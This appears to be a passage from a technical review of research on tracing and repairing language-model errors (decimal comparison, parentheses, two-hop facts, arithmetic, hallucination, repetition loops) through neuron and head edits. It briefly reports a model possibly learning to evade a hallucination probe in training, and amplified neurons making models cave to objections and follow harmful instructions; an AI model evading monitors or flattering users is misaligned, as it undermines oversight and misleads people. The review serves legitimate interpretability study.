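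| Range | Sample test | Transluce | Sandoval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other number pairs | Which is larger, 7.9 or 7.85? | 320 pairs, with the shorter number larger in all of them | Worked on one of the two pairs that showed the error |
| Other wordings | "Is 9.11 less than 9.8?", or a word problem about two planks | Two wordings, combined in one score | One wording that failed |
| Related tasks | Sort 9.6, 9.11 and 9.75, or subtract 9.8 from 9.11 | Not tested | Not tested |
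| Other models | The same questions put to Llama-3.1-70B | Not tested | Measured the error in five other models but tried no repair on them |

The evidence that repairs generalize is strongest for number pairs, where Transluce's fixed set of neurons raised overall accuracy across all 320 pairs. Sandoval's patch can't generalize as far because it copies activations from a run in which the model answers the same question correctly. For each new pair, someone must first find a wording that gets a correct answer, and could then use that wording instead of the patch.

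Transluce tested two wordings, which is few given that a change of wording moved the error rate from 0% to 100% in Sandoval's tests. The reported rise in average accuracy from 55% to 76% could also include a decline on one wording. For example, the averages would be the same if suppression raised accuracy from 30% to 90% with one wording and lowered it from 80% to 62% with the other. A better test would use several dozen wordings and report the worst result as well as the average.

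Sorting is a useful related task because different rules produce different orders. From smallest to largest, the three numbers in the table are 9.11, 9.6, 9.75. The whole-number rule gives 9.6, 9.11, 9.75, and a habit of treating shorter numbers as larger would put 9.6 last. Subtracting 9.8 from 9.11 is useful because the model can't reach the answer, −0.69, by picking one of two options. If the verse neurons distort the model's value for 9.11, suppressing them should help with both tasks. If they only affect the final choice between two numbers, suppressing them may help with neither. Researchers would also have to check that the model can subtract 9.80 from 9.11, where both numbers have two decimal places, since it may just be bad at subtraction.

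Neuron numbers, like head numbers, apply only within one model, so only the procedure can carry over to another, and it needs a new database of neuron descriptions. The new model may not need the repair at all. Sandoval tested the original question on Pythia-160M, two of Google's Gemma models, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. His error rates are unreliable, but if they are roughly right, instruction training nearly removed the error in the Gemma models (from 80% to 5% in one) and made it slightly more common in both Llama models.

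### Questions to which 9.11 is the right answer

A repair that always suppresses the verse neurons may break answers about software versions and verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. Comparing 8 and 11 as whole numbers gives the wrong answer for decimals but the right one for versions and verses. Neither study reported a test on such questions. The risk is real, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has already given the decimal answer to a question about versions.

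The suppressed neurons might contribute only an interfering religious association, in which case the model would order versions no worse than before. If they support numbering in general, the repair would fix some errors and cause others. The most direct test is to have the model order the same 320 pairs as versions and as verses, with and without suppression. Researchers should also test the model's knowledge of the Bible, for example by asking which book a line comes from.

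One way around the problem is to suppress the neurons only when the question is about decimals. That requires a gate, a component that recognises which reading of the question is correct, and the model may have gone wrong by failing at this same task. The table shows how much the scores depend on the gate. The decimal scores of 55% and 76% are Transluce's. The version scores of 90% for the normal model and 70% under suppression are invented. The gate's mistakes are assumed to be unrelated to the model's.

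| Policy | Decimal questions | Version questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never suppress | 55.0 | 90.0 | 72.5 |
| Always suppress | 76.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Gate that is right half the time | 65.5 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Gate that is right 90% of the time | 73.9 | 88.0 | 81.0 |

A gate that guesses at random gains nothing, and constant suppression does little better, while a gate that is right nine times in ten gains over eight points. Real gates may do worse, because they could misjudge the same questions as the model, especially if they read the same activations. However, Yuchi and colleagues found that probes can recover numerical information that a model's answers do not reflect, and the intended reading of a question could be available in the same way. When "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" is asked without context, the text doesn't determine the intended reading, so a gate can only follow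 convention.

Researchers who edit facts in models have met a similar difficulty. *Consecutive Batch Model Editing with HooK Layers* (2024) describes a method that adds layers to block edits on inputs outside their scope, with a threshold for deciding what to block. In experiments on GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, a loose initial threshold did best over the first 60 editing steps at carrying an edit over to related inputs, but it was consistently the worst at leaving unrelated inputs alone. A very strict threshold left unrelated inputs untouched because the layers blocked nearly everything, including the edits themselves. The paper calls it practically unrealistic to choose the best fixed threshold in advance, and its method adjusts the threshold during editing.

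### Side effects that researchers have measured

Transluce's published test covers only decimal questions. Removing random sets of 500 neurons left decimal accuracy almost unchanged, but that gives little evidence about other abilities and none about the effect of removing the Bible neurons.

To check for damage from suppressing his eight neurons, Sandoval counted the incoherent answers at each setting, meaning any answer that did not directly compare the two numbers. This measures damage only on the question he was trying to repair. To check other topics, he ran the prompt "Who is Nicholas Carlini?" and found the eight neurons barely active, so setting them to zero would probably have been harmless on that prompt. But his strongest setting, −5, pushes the residual stream hard in the direction opposite to each neuron's usual output, even on text where the neuron is normally inactive. His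 check therefore supports only the mildest setting, zero.

*Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested side effects more thoroughly, while repairing a different fault in two small Qwen3.5 models that answer questions about images. On many questions these models repeat themselves until they reach the limit of 16,384 tokens, and the answer is lost. Fan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record of the failures on 512 practice questions and let it rewrite the small model's weights directly, without training. Astra could test its ideas in up to 40 runs of the model on practice questions.

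Several copies of Astra worked independently. Fan and colleagues then compared each edited model with its starting version on 1,000 questions that no copy had seen. An edit passed if it raised accuracy and reduced the share of cut-off answers by more than twice the standard error, the typical size of chance variation. They kept the most accurate edit that passed and tested it on six public benchmarks.

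The smaller model went through two edits. The first came from a blog post in which Astra worked only on math word problems, and the second came from Fan and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Unrepaired | First edit | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 50.6 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVerse) | 21.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
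| Mixed reasoning (MMStar) | 47.3 | 53.4 | 57.4 |
| Hallucination (HallusionBench) | 61.1 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| Objects present in a picture (POPE) | 86.5 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Finding an item on a screen (ScreenSpot-v2) | 22.2 | 38.0 | 36.4 |
| Average | 48.2 | 55.0 | 56.1 |

With both edits, the model scored higher than the unrepaired model on every benchmark. The second edit raised the average by 1.1 points, but the score for finding items on a screen fell by 1.6 points. The average alone doesn't show this fall, which could be noise because the model answered each question only once.

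On the larger model, the edit helped most with finding items on a screen, a task absent from the practice questions, so the repair held well beyond the range in which Astra had found it. A much simpler rule, which cuts off the model's reasoning near the token limit and makes it answer, did nearly as well. The rule reached 77.7% on that benchmark, and the edit combined with the rule reached 78.1%. Fan and colleagues also tried a fixed recipe that finds a direction associated with failing answers and removes it from every component that writes to the residual stream. On the larger model, every edit from this recipe reduced accuracy by more than the recipe's own check allowed.

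These results are encouraging, but they probably make the decimal repair look better than it is. An endless loop prevents a model from answering any question, so removing loops helps almost everywhere. The whole-number rule is wrong for decimals but right for version numbers, so removing it would make version comparisons worse. All six benchmarks also involve images, so they would not reveal a change in how the models handle plain text.

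### The comparison with a software fix

When a programmer repairs a function, three things help contain the consequences. A specification defines correct behaviour. A colleague can read the change, usually a few lines, before approving it. Regression tests check that everything that worked before still works. Each of these has a partial counterpart in a language model.

The specification for comparing decimals is exact, so a few lines of code can generate millions of pairs of decimals with their correct answers. But there is no specification of when a question is about decimals, or of what a given neuron is supposed to do. Automatic descriptions of neurons are a weak substitute because they predict a neuron's activity only roughly.

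Anyone can check or reverse a repair that sets 500 listed neurons to zero, but a reader can't work out its consequences from the list. Fan and colleagues significantly improved their smaller model by applying their method again to the repaired weights, this time changing just six numbers. A reviewer can usually predict what a six-line change to a program will do, but nobody could predict the effects of changing six weights without running the model.

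Regression tests exist as benchmarks and as held-out questions like Fan and colleagues' 1,000. They differ from software tests in being statistical. If a model answers half of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

which is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions. A side effect that costs one point would disappear in that noise, and it would take about 10,000 questions to bring the standard error down to half a point. Asking both versions of the model the same questions reduces the noise, but doesn't remove it when the answers involve random sampling. Fan and colleagues ran into this directly. When they asked Astra only to raise accuracy, it mostly committed no edit at all. They had it target the share of looping answers instead, which falls by many standard errors when a repair works.

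A programmer who repairs a function can list the parts of the program that call it and test those. A language model has no such list, because all 458,752 neurons compute a value on every token of every text. Researchers could make a partial substitute by running the unmodified model over a large collection of text and finding the passages where the 500 Bible neurons contribute most to the residual stream. Those passages are the natural place to start testing, because zeroing the neurons would change the model's internal state most there. The search would also show whether the neurons are strongly active on text that no one would think to check, such as lists of software releases or legal clauses.

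### Repairs with a guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove that a repair works instead of relying on tests. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) define the problem of changing a network so that it provably gives the right output on a specified set of inputs. They also wanted the repair to carry over to similar inputs, leave the network's behavior on dissimilar ones unchanged, and be quick to compute.

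A weight in an ordinary network affects both how large a neuron's output is and whether the neuron switches on at all. Changing one weight can flip neurons on and off, which makes the effect on the network's output very hard to solve for. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by keeping two copies of the network. The original copy stays frozen and determines which neurons are on. The repair changes weights only in the other copy, which computes the values. For any given input, the output then depends linearly on the changes to one layer.

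Their toy network takes one number and returns one number. It gives −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are changes to three of the numbers in the first layer, the new outputs are

*N′*(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

*N′*(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

Setting Δ₂ to 0.6 and Δ₃ to 1.14, and leaving Δ₄ at zero, gives −0.8 and −0.19, which meets both requirements. For large networks, standard linear programming software finds the smallest change that satisfies every requirement, or proves that no change to that layer can. The guarantee covers correctness on the listed inputs and the size of the weight change, but not the size of the change in behaviour, which Sotoudeh and Thakur had to measure.

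The repairs were tested on three networks. The smallest, with 13,350 weights, advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. After a repair of ten flat slices of its input space, it was right on 94.7% of 5,466 other situations that it had previously got wrong, and it was still right on all 5,466 that it had previously got right. Ordinary fine-tuning made it wrong on 650 of the latter. A network of 88,010 weights that reads handwritten digits scored 19.5% on images with added fog. Repairing its last layer along 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy one, raised that score to 65.5% but lowered its score on clear images by 5.9 points. Repairing the layer before it raised the foggy score a little less and lowered the clear score by only 2.4 points. The largest network, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, could be repaired on up to 752 photographs.

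Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, some 11,000 times as many. Later methods have closed part of the gap. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) computed bounds on a network's output that depend on the new weights. They used these bounds to edit versions of BERT, an older Google language model with roughly 110 million weights, that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers have since imposed hard constraints on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, but on the gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, and not on the answers.

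Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, give the clearest figures for what a guaranteed repair of a language model costs elsewhere. They repaired BERT and a smaller relative, DistilBERT, on texts that attackers had altered slightly to cause mistakes. One task was judging sentiment and the other was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both have two possible answers. For each text, Hsu and colleagues calculate the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its rival, and a positive gap means that the model is right. Their method then looks for a small change to the layer before the last that satisfies two conditions:

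gap ≥ 1.0 for every text on the repair list

gap ≥ 0.3 for every text on a second list of answers to preserve

Since the gap isn't exactly linear in the weights, the method solves an approximate version of the problem, updates the weights and repeats, which took four to six rounds. It then checks the result on the real network. In all four experiments, the repaired model classified every text on the two lists correctly. The table shows what happened to texts on neither list. The model had classified all the unlisted ordinary texts correctly just before the repair, so their score started at 100% and could only stay there or fall.

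| Task and model | Texts repaired | Texts on the preserve list | Unlisted ordinary texts still right | New altered texts right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 108 | 800 | 91.4% of 2,000 | 22.3%, 69.0% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 105 | 800 | 92.7% of 2,000 | 23.2%, 64.7% |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 47 | 200 | 83.8% of 500 | 37.4%, 44.1% |
| Entailment, BERT | 50 | 200 | 86.2% of 500 | 39.3%, 47.9% |

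The sentiment repair also worked well on new altered texts, but it introduced errors in DistilBERT on 172 of the 2,000 ordinary texts, more than the 108 texts it was meant to repair. For entailment, repairing 47 texts introduced errors in DistilBERT on 81 of the 500 ordinary texts and brought little improvement on new altered texts. Training a few extra weights in the same layer did less damage, keeping 97% to 99% accuracy on ordinary texts, but corrected only 45.5% to 91.9% of the listed errors.

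When Hsu and colleagues left out the preserve list, accuracy on ordinary texts fell to nearly zero. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so a score near zero means that the repaired model had reversed almost all of its earlier answers. Reversing every answer satisfies the repair list, because the model had been wrong about every text on it. Transluce's result could have the same problem, since a reversed whole-number rule would get a perfect score on its questions.

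A formal repair of the decimal error would need a preserve list that includes versions, verses and dates, as well as decimal pairs in which the longer number is larger. Even then, the proof would cover only the listed questions. There are about a billion pairs of decimals that share the part before the point and have up to three digits on each side of it, and each pair can appear in countless wordings. Hsu and colleagues certify that the answer can't change within a small region around each repaired text, but that region consists of vectors inside the model, and nobody has translated it into a set of rewordings. They leave models that generate text, such as Llama, to future work.

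### From suppression to a lasting change

Suppression doesn't change the weights, but it can easily be made permanent if the chosen value is zero. Replacing a neuron's vector *v* with zeros in the weights has the same effect as holding its activation at zero on every token. Anyone who downloads the edited weights then gets the repair without extra code, along with all its side effects on every question.

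Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting and changing the internal workings of models, has proposed something more selective. As MIT Technology Review reported on 30 April 2026, the idea is to retrain a model so that it avoids its Bible neurons when doing maths. The neurons would remain available for questions about the Bible, and training would have to supply the gate. One way to do this would be to add a penalty to the usual training loss on maths questions,

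loss = error in the answer + λ × (sum of *aᵢ*² over the Bible neurons)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. On other text the penalty would be absent.

Such a penalty applies to particular neurons and not to the comparison they support, so training could satisfy it by moving the whole-number rule into neurons with other labels. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's account of a podcast conversation, Tom McGrath of Goodfire argues more generally that training will find a way around any attempt to stop a model from learning what the loss rewards, and that a successful method has to change what the loss rewards. For decimals, this would depend mostly on the practice questions. If they include pairs like 9.6 and 9.75 as well as 9.8 and 9.11, the whole-number rule and the preference for shorter numbers both produce wrong answers, and moving either of them to other neurons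 wouldn't help. If the questions resemble Transluce's 1,280, a preference for shorter numbers would satisfy the loss completely.

To reduce hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things, Goodfire trained a model using a probe that looked for signs of hallucination in a frozen copy of the model. The company hoped this would make it easier for the model in training to stop hallucinating than to evade the probe. The method is hard to apply to the decimal error, because the frozen copy's Bible neurons would respond the same way to "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" however the other model had changed. To learn whether the retrained model still uses its Bible neurons, researchers have to examine that model.

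Goodfire doesn't seem to have published a result for the decimal error. *Understand and debug your AI model*, a page for its product Silico, promises to let users build models "with the precision of written software". For another intervention, it claims "no degradation in standard benchmarks", but benchmarks of the usual size can miss small losses, as well as larger ones on subjects they don't cover.

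Other methods protect existing abilities by restricting how the weights can change. Some changes quickly harm a model's performance on reference material while others hardly affect it, and *CrispEdit* (2026) makes only the second kind. It is intended for models with billions of weights, so it could in principle apply to Llama-3.1-8B. Which changes count as harmless depends on the reference material, however, just as Hsu and colleagues' guarantee depended on their list. If the material includes no questions about which software version is newer, the method does not specifically protect the model's answers to them.

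A fair trial of the retraining proposal would need three copies of the same model. Researchers would train all three on the same decimal and version questions, one with the penalty on Bible neurons, one with no penalty, and one with the penalty on 500 neurons that are equally active on the numerals but have other labels. They would test each copy on new number pairs, new wordings, sorting and subtraction, and on versions, verses and knowledge of the Bible. Ordinary fine-tuning worked well in Yuchi and colleagues' experiments, so the penalty would have to beat a strong alternative. If the copy with no penalty did as well, finding the Bible neurons might have helped to explain the error, but it would not have helped to repair it.

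## Other reasoning errors traced to internal parts and repaired

Repair would be of little use if it worked only on the decimal comparison error. Researchers have also looked inside models for the sources of miscounted letters, unbalanced parentheses, wrong answers to questions that combine two facts, incorrect sums, invented facts and lists that get stuck. The evidence ranges from one forum user's experience with one prompt to tests on unseen questions with random edits as a control.

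### Counting letters

The weakest case comes from a reader's comment on the forum LessWrong, under Transluce's launch announcement. The reader asked Llama "How many rs are in berry?" and it answered zero. Transluce's interface showed groups of active neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

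This account closely resembles the one about Bible verses, but it covers only one prompt. The reader reported no tests on other words, including words with one or three r's, and no comparison with random sets of neurons. The rupee explanation would be easy to test by asking "How many times does the letter r occur in berry?", which avoids the ambiguous "rs". If Llama still answered zero, the currency neurons would be an unlikely cause.

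Luck is also a serious possibility. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 questions about how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts. If Llama behaves similarly on "berry", any change that stops it answering zero has about a one in three chance of making it answer two.

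Datta and colleagues also looked for the cause. They trained probes to read the count from the activations, with no word in both the training and the test set, and found information about letters in the early and middle layers. They then patched activations between pairs of questions with different answers, such as the number of a's in "apple" and in "ada". They measured the effect of each part as

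restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_ada) / (Δ_apple − Δ_ada)

where Δ is the score of the right count for "apple" minus the average score of the two strongest wrong counts. A negative share means that the part pushes the right count down. The parts with negative shares were mainly the MLPs of the last two layers, and sometimes attention heads in the last layer.

On this account, the model partly works out the count and then loses it near the output, and it is not confused about rupees. This diagnoses the error but does not yet repair it. The patching used only pairs in which the model already preferred the right count for the first question. Experiments would still have to show that weakening the late MLPs corrects questions the model gets wrong without doing harm elsewhere. Avoiding harm is doubtful because these layers shape every output.

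### Closing parentheses

Rai and colleagues studied errors that language models make when closing parentheses in code. The Python fragment "print(str(str(123", for example, needs three closing parentheses. Each model they tested has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it must choose among them. All seven models, which had between 124 million and 7 billion weights, were always right when the answer was one or two, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0% when it was four.

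To trace the error, Rai and colleagues converted the output of each attention head and neuron into token scores, as if that part alone produced the answer. They counted a part as sound if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time for more than one of the four answers. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70% for one answer and six reached it for two. Only head 0 in layer 30 reached it for all four. That head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%.

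Neurons did worse. For one answer, 852 neurons reached 70%, while six did so for two answers and none for more. Rai and colleagues explain that a neuron's vector is fixed, so it can promote only two sets of tokens, one when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. One CodeLlama neuron had an average activation of −1.04 when the answer was one parenthesis and 1.29 when it was four. When its activation was positive, it promoted the tokens for both three and four, so it could not help the model choose between them.

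Rai and colleagues strengthened the sound heads and left the faulty parts unchanged. They ranked the sound heads and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate questions. They used the same heads for all four answers and at every token. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With sixty heads, accuracy reached about 100% in every case except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Strengthening neurons did little or nothing. In GPT-2 XL on three parentheses, strengthening sixty neurons had no effect, while strengthening five heads repaired the error completely.

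More than one set of heads can repair the same error. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two sets of four heads, with none in common, raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads did the same, but adding five more cut accuracy to 4%. A search for heads that the model relies on for the task had identified those five, but they worked at earlier tokens, where they could not affect the answer directly. A part's importance for a task is therefore a poor guide to whether strengthening it will help.

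Rai and colleagues also checked general coding ability on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. With twenty heads strengthened, CodeLlama-7b solved one problem fewer, Pythia-6.9b one more and Llama2-7b nine more. With up to sixty strengthened, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence that the small repair does little harm. There is weaker evidence that the repair generalizes, because the test questions for each answer differed from the practice questions only in a three-digit number. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data may have exaggerated the benefit.

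They then applied the same method to sums with two numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after they strengthened thirty heads.

| Operation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9b | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.0 → 0.0 | 25.4 → 31.7 | 82.3 → 84.3 |
| Subtraction | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 87.9 → 88.0 |
| Multiplication | 17.5 → 17.5 | 14.4 → 34.7 | 74.1 → 80.1 |
| Division | 19.7 → 23.7 | 19.9 → 34.8 | 78.2 → 79.9 |

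The heads came from a new ranking on arithmetic questions, so the method carried over but the repair did not. The gains were also much smaller. GPT-2 XL started at 0% on both addition and three and four parentheses, but only the parentheses improved. A score of zero is therefore not enough to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it.

### Questions that combine two facts

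Some models can identify John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as his spouse, but fail to correctly complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each of six models, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) collected hundreds of questions where the model got both facts right separately but the combination wrong.

To find out when a model identifies Lennon, Biran and colleagues took the vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and inserted it into another prompt, which led the model to describe what the vector represented. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate person, such as Lennon, first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right, and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. They suspected that late identification caused the wrong answers, because by the time the model has identified Lennon, it may have passed the layers that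 store facts about him.

They tested this by back-patching. They saved the vector from a later layer, ran the same question again, and wrote the vector into an earlier layer at the same token. This let the model use its earlier layers a second time, with no outside information. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. For LLaMA 3 8B, it corrected 39% at the last token of the first fact and 47% at the last token of the question.

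These figures show only what back-patching could achieve, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any choice of later and earlier layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers allows 496 such choices, so some successes may be luck. The models still scored 100% on the questions they had already answered correctly, but under the same generous rule. To test a usable repair, researchers would need to choose one pair of layers in advance and report both the answers it corrects and those it makes wrong. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical method in its present form, and that prompting a model to write out its steps would be far more effective.

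Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, permanently changed the model's weights. In one of their examples, LLaMA-2-7B gives France as the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin. Dupin is a fictional French detective, but his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. The researchers ran the model on a question like this and on a simpler version that names the creator, then copied the output of one part at a time from the second run into the first. The attention outputs of layers 18 and 19 at the last token had the largest effect.

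Their method, CREME, then edits the matrix *W* through which the attention step in such a layer writes to the residual stream. If *k* is what entered the matrix on the failing question and *v* is what came out on the simpler one, the edited matrix *Ŵ* has to satisfy

*Ŵ*ᵀ*k* = *v*

while changing the matrix's output on ordinary text from Wikipedia as little as possible. The table shows how often the right answer was more probable than the model's earlier wrong answer, in percent.

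| Model | Question used for the edit | Same question in other words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.5 → 87.5 | 35.7 → 52.9 |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | 58.0 → 95.3 | 42.7 → 70.5 |

The measure is lenient, since it already counted the models as right on more than half of the questions before the edit, although Li and colleagues had chosen questions that the models got wrong. The improvement carried over to other questions about the same intermediate fact. For example, after the edit about Poe's country, the model also changed its answer about where Dupin's creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. On unrelated questions, the probability of the newly favoured answer rose by 86% on average from a very low level. An earlier method, which inserts the intermediate answer directly, raised it by about 2,700%.

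CREME needs the simpler question but not the final answer. Writing that question requires knowing that Poe created Dupin, and anyone who knows this could put it in the prompt.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) reports a related timing problem in arithmetic, where models compute results mostly in higher layers but check them in middle layers, before the results are fully available. Adding activations from higher layers to the residual stream in lower layers made the models much better at detecting errors in sums.

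### Disabling arithmetic and repairing it

Many studies of arithmetic turn a model's right answers into wrong ones instead of repairing errors. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, disabled each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-7B in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. Disabling any one of 976 heads lowered accuracy by 2% at most. Disabling head 22 in layer 17 lowered overall accuracy from 74.8% to 53.4% and accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

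Yu and Ananiadou then looked for the neurons through which this head acts on one-digit sums and differences. For "3+5=", the most important neuron is in layer 28 and promotes tokens such as "8", "eight" and "VIII". Disabling the head reduced this neuron's activation from 6.21 to 0.95. When they disabled the 99 most important neurons for each problem, the model answered none correctly. Disabling all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 instead reduced accuracy by only 3.9%.

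This is strong evidence that the model needs those neurons to do one-digit arithmetic, but it offers no way to correct a wrong sum. A repair has to change a wrong answer into the right one without being given the right one. The neuron that promotes "8" would also promote it when the model wrongly answers "3+4=" with 8. Suppressing that neuron might remove the mistake, but it would make the model worse at "3+5=". Such experiments are more useful for showing which parts a repair should leave alone.

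Disabling neurons can also make them look more specialised than they are. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tests "typo neurons", which are thought to help Gemma 2 models recognise misspelt words. In one model, accuracy on misspelt words was 73% with these neurons disabled and 87% with an equal number of random neurons disabled. On correctly spelt words, the figures were 84% and 98%. The difference was 14 points in both cases, so the neurons seem to help with recognising words in general.

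Patching can correct arithmetic errors. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines problems that a model gets wrong in one format, such as symbols, and for which a run on the same problem in words or code can supply replacement activations. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from that run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, patching from words corrected about 90%, while patching from code gave less consistent results and became less effective with more neurons. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing.

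The random control makes this much better evidence than the comment about "berry". But, as with Sandoval's patch, the donor run may simply supply the answer, and an experiment in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) makes this likely. The paper identified groups of neurons associated with single digits of the result. Copying the units-digit group's activations from a run on 261 + 512 (773) into a run on 347 + 231 (578) made the model answer 573. If such neurons hold finished digits, copying their activations corrects a sum by supplying digits of the answer, without fixing the calculation. To count as a repair, the change would have to work on new sums without a donor.

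One way to repair a model without a donor is to change the weights of the suspect neurons. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) does this for failures in code generation, using an attribution score close to Monitor's to find "buggy neurons" and then updating them. The goal is to find neurons that would correct the output if changed, and switching them off is only one possible change.

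### Made-up answers

Hallucination is a harder test because the model may not have the fact it is asked for. In that case, suppression could at most lead it to answer "I don't know."

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that predict made-up answers. They had every model answer each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they measured the length of the vector it added as a share of the length of the whole layer's output, and averaged this over the tokens of the answer. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they called H-Neurons, made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of six models.

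In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 0.002% of neurons, or about nine. A classifier using them recognised made-up answers to new trivia questions 70.1% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, it scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the score on those questions was 96.7%.

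Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and misleading text, give up right answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The neurons seem to affect how readily a model goes along with a request. This would help explain why a model invents an answer when it has none, but going along with requests is also much of what makes a model useful. Gao and colleagues conclude that effective control requires more than simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons.

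Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two related 4-billion-weight Google models, Gemma 3 and the medical model MedGemma. Detection worked again, but suppressing the neurons did not raise accuracy. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons at zero | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
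|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons influence the answers because suppressing them caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy. However, their significance test compared suppression with the unchanged model, not with suppression of random neurons, which produced a drop more than half as large on trivia. Either way, a repair should raise accuracy, not lower it. They also marked every refusal as incorrect, so the figures can't show whether the model sometimes admitted ignorance instead of inventing an answer, which would be an improvement.

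They also found that the chosen neurons were largely interchangeable with others. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions for Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had not selected. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, any two resulting sets shared 45% to 69% of their neurons on average. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, silencing the selected one leaves the others active.

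The neurons may not carry over to other subjects either. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six subjects, including law, finance and faults in code. They measured detection by the probability that a classifier ranks a random made-up answer above a random correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.783 when they tested a classifier on the subject it was trained on, but 0.563 when they tested it on another. Cavus and colleagues got better results, from 0.626 to 0.868, when they moved classifiers between three sets of factual questions, perhaps because those subjects are more alike. A repair that used these neurons would at least need testing in each new subject.

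### Lists that get stuck

The most carefully controlled repair by suppression targeted a failure to finish a list. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a study from the company EdgeRunner AI, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined four of Google's Gemma 4 models. Asked to name the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then gave Volans for every remaining number.

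The usual remedy for repetition is to penalise words that have already occurred, but code has to repeat words. With a strong penalty, the next larger model, E4B, replaced a standard command in the programming language Rust with one that doesn't exist, and it kept writing until it hit the length limit in 22 of 30 programs.

Lazaridis and colleagues recorded a run that looped, set the attention or MLP output of each layer to zero in turn, and measured how the probability of the repeated token changed. They ranked neurons by attribution within the layers that changed it most, then tried edits on complete answers and kept those that reduced looping most. They set three of 430,080 neurons to zero in E4B and 1,062 in the 31-billion-weight model. In E2B they reversed the sign of one neuron and strengthened another, because reversing the first alone had lowered a benchmark score. In the fourth model,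 which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, they switched off three experts.

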